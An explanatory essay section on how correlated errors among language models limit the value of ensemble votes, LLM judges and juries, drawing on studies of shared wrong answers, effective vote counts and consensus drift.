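Two ensemble members whose answers are independent given the truth may still agree often, because both are responding to the same truth. The theorems of Prelec and of Srinivasan and colleagues assume this conditional independence, and so does the peer elicitation game that Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran on language models.

The graders in the running example meet this condition. Now suppose a flawed handbook makes all of them misjudge the same 10% of essays. They err independently on the rest, and each is still right 80% of the time overall.

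| | All errors independent | Shared error on 10% of essays |
|---|---|---|
| One grader is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two graders agree | 68% | 82% |
| Pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| A majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| A unanimous verdict of three is right | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| A majority of nine is right | 98.0% | 89.9% |

The shared error raises agreement, lowers the accuracy of the vote and nearly doubles the graders' pay. The graders in both columns are all honest, so a stronger incentive for honesty would change nothing. Adding graders doesn't help much either, since no majority can be right more than 90% of the time. When nine graders agree unanimously, they are right only 76% of the time, less often than when three do. This is because independent slips sometimes prevent unanimity on the correct answer but never on the shared mistake.

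### How often models choose the same wrong option

Overall agreement is a poor test of independence, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They compared 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, using about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against one-third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, from Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

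Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture, which was known only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8 points. On HELM, the study estimates that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 13 points more often than two average models do. Choosing accurate models from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors.

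The one-third baseline tends to overstate how alike models are, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and two unrelated models could both choose the same plausible one. A peer-prediction scheme rewards the agreement whatever its cause. Shared mistakes also distort scoring by a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes as correct wherever it had made the same ones.

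Language models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, without answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

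### A preference for the letter A

Models sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet several pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35.

A habit like this can look like a shared gap in knowledge. If several models lack the same fact, they should all fail the questions that need it, so those questions will be right or wrong together across the group. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such clusters in the answers of 24 models to 500 questions, after adjusting for differences in the models' overall ability, and found one large cluster. When he moved the answer options to different letters and asked again, the pattern depended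 on the letter of the correct answer and barely on the question.

The main pattern came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time with the options in their original order. This made it look accurate on questions whose answer was "A". Without that model, differences in overall skill could explain what was left of the pattern, while removing any other single model hardly changed it. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the answer in each of the four positions. This left a marginal effect that depended on two pairs of near-identical models and perhaps on Llama-3.2-1B again.

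Ali tested whether questions cluster, not whether two models choose the same wrong option, so this doesn't overturn the findings of Kim and colleagues. It is still a reason to rotate the options before treating agreement between models as evidence. Even without rotation, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would give no reward for always answering "A". It would, however, reward models for being drawn to the same plausible mistake on each question, which rotation doesn't prevent.

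### Nine judges and two votes

A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

independent votes, in the sense that the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with that many independent voters. In the handbook example φ is 0.44, so nine graders are worth about two. As k grows the total approaches 1/φ, and further voters add almost nothing.

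In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

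Some correlation between judges' errors is expected because some items are hard for everybody. To allow for this, Kohli simulated judges who had the real judges' error rates but voted independently, given the correct label and the item's difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real judges' unanimous verdicts should have been almost always correct, but they were right 90.9% of the time. Methods that weight judges by accuracy or estimate their error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap, even when given the correct labels.

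The correct label here was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed on these items. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", so some of the shared error may come from the judges reading that word more strictly than people did. But the panel was also worth only about two votes in a separate test on pairs of chatbot responses, so the result doesn't depend on this one task.

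### The vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) has the most direct comparison of an ensemble's vote with its individual members. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
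| Majority vote | 0.843 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one model is right | 0.984 |

The researchers conclude that the group knows the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. The first claim is doubtful, because fifteen models guessing independently at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so a figure of 98.4% is not evidence of hidden knowledge. The second claim goes beyond the experiment, which tested only a majority vote. Still, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried five rules, including the surprisingly popular rule, on yes-or-no questions, and none was consistently better than a single answer from one model.

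The 87% is also hard to interpret because the researchers give no chance baseline. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, such as those about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include.

The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models. Someone with no answer key wouldn't know that Gemini was the best, so they would do better to trust the vote than a model chosen at random.

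### What pairwise correlation misses

If every model gets a question wrong, any rule that picks one of their answers, such as a vote, gets it wrong too. The accuracy of such a rule therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine β.

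An example with three models, each wrong half the time, shows why. In all three cases below, knowing whether one model is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is.

| How the errors fall | All three wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% |
| Always on none or exactly two of the models | 0% |
| Always on one or all three of the models | 25% |

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times the 2.1% predicted from the models' pairwise correlations. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7%.

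On one set of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time. Picking a model with the right answer whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen built four systems to choose a model for each question, but they achieved almost none of this gain. When the models were equally good, however, a varied ensemble beat a more correlated one.

### Where consensus works

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) makes the best case for consensus. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, served as the jury. Each juror solved the problem once without seeing the candidates or the other jurors' work. Liu then selected the candidate whose final answer matched the answers of the most jurors. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method selected a correct candidate.

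| Test | Most common of the 12 answers | One model scores the candidates | Jury | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

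The jury was also the best method on the two remaining tests. On the four tests where Liu compared it with models trained to recognise correct solutions, it matched or beat all of them without needing labelled data.

This method suits mathematics because independent slips in a long calculation rarely produce the same number, whereas two models that miss a multiple-choice question have only a few wrong answers to choose from. A single model asked 12 times tends to repeat its own mistake. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families, so mixing families helps but leaves most of the correlation in place.

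Part of the improvement could come from jurors that are better than Qwen. To separate this from the effect of variety, Liu compared juries of different models with juries made of repeated answers from each of those models, so that average accuracy was equal. Variety added 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but almost nothing on GPQA or AIME 2025.

These results are compatible with those of Kohli and of Manrique and colleagues, who compared a vote with its best member. Liu mainly compares a vote with other ways of choosing among one model's answers, and acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest juror when the jurors are very unequal.

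### A formula for unanimous mistakes

Liu's formula estimates how often the whole jury will agree on the same wrong answer, an error that no rule based on agreement can catch. It uses three measurements:

- a, the average accuracy of the jurors;
- ρ, the average correlation between their errors;
- s, the chance that a juror who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer.

The model behind it gives each problem its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) that reproduces a and ρ. With M jurors and k = 1/ρ − 1, the rate of unanimous mistakes is

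s^M · Π [(1 − a) · k + j] / (k + j),

where the product runs over j from 0 to M − 1. The product is the chance that all the jurors are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all make the popular mistake.

Four jurors who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on 0.16% of problems if their errors were independent, and on 6.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.47. At that correlation, they would all give the same wrong answer on 2.6% of problems if s is 0.8, but on only 0.4% if s is 0.5. Jurors who fail on the same problems are therefore less likely to agree on a wrong answer when their wrong answers are scattered.

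When several wrong answers are popular, as in MMLU-Pro with its ten options, Liu replaces s^M with a sum of such terms, one for each of those answers. A companion formula predicts the vote's accuracy. Across seven tests, the predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for accuracy and 0.9 for unanimous mistakes. The measured rate of unanimous mistakes was zero on both AIME tests, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. A unanimous jury was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro, so unanimity means little until someone has measured how reliable it is in that field.

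That measurement needs correct answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough, and the pattern of popular mistakes carried over well from one test to another, but a and ρ have to come from the field in question. A developer can therefore use the formula to judge how far to trust a jury on problems like those people have already solved, but not on questions beyond human ability, where nobody can supply a and ρ.

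The formula also assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, so it predicts that the rate of unanimous mistakes falls towards zero as the jury grows. A misconception that every model holds would keep the actual rate above zero. For nine of the handbook graders, whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, the formula predicts unanimous mistakes on 2.7% of essays, but the true figure is 10%. Chen's measurements suggest that real models do share some misconceptions.

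Liu examined the six GPQA questions that the jury unanimously got wrong. In two, the grading program failed to recognise a correct answer. In a third, the jurors gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. The other three looked like real shared errors, such as jurors making the same assumption about how to count a particle's revolutions in an accelerator. The true rate of shared error is therefore lower than 3.0%, and grading problems might also explain some of the low scores on GPQA.

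### Which differences between models matter

Using a more accurate model can reduce individual errors much more than it reduces a group's joint failures. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which three copies of a model each had to work out what a teammate believed. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut individual errors from 32% to 11%. But the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%, so most of the stronger model's remaining errors were shared by all its copies. Three copies of the stronger model were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers, compared with 1.64 for the weaker one. Mixing different models removed the shared misreadings, though some situations were still hard for all of them.

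Giving copies of one model different instructions is an easier way to vary a group. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this in a mathematics competition, telling some copies to start with small cases and others to work backwards, and concluded that it did not work.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify varied models in advance, without any answer key. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different two models' texts were by compressing them. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, the distance between x and y is

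[C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Two texts built from similar sequences compress well together, so the distance between them is small. The researchers shuffled the texts to estimate how much of the distance came only from how often each character appears, then removed that part.

Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten. Chance-corrected joint failure was about half as common among the most distant fifth of pairs as among the closest. Differences in what the responses meant did not predict joint failure on their own, so two models can express different opinions and still make the same mistakes.

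This is useful because it needs no labels, but a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The researchers did not build any ensembles, so it is unknown whether choosing distant models would improve a vote. Even the most distant pairs shared errors more often than chance.

### Groups that talk themselves into it

When models can read one another's answers, even errors that were independent at first can spread. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after receiving a peer's. The claims included popular falsehoods, such as the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory.

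In classical models of opinion, people move towards the average of what they hear, so the group's average stays the same. The language models' average drifted. If each round of discussion shifts the group's average confidence by b, then after T rounds it is

m(T) = m(0) + T · b,

up to a maximum of 1. A drift of only 0.02 per round takes a group from 30% to 90% confidence in thirty rounds. The smallest model's confidence rose by about the same amount for true claims as for false ones, so it was agreeing with its peers without weighing evidence.

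Dhayalkar fitted these reactions and used the fits to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the groups usually ended up believing the false claims. Groups of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 83% of runs. Real groups of 12 agents gave similar results. After eight rounds, that Qwen model's groups had an average confidence of 73% in false claims, compared with 14% for Llama's. How the agents were connected made little difference. In the simulations, making a tenth of the agents always believe the truth moved the final average by at most 15 points, so a well-informed minority could not correct the group.

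The real groups discussed only two false claims, and the largest models tested are far weaker than current ones. Four of the eight models rejected the false claims, and size did not determine which ones did, so a designer would have to test each model. Collecting every answer before the models see one another's, as Liu did, prevents this kind of drift, but it does not remove misconceptions the models already had.
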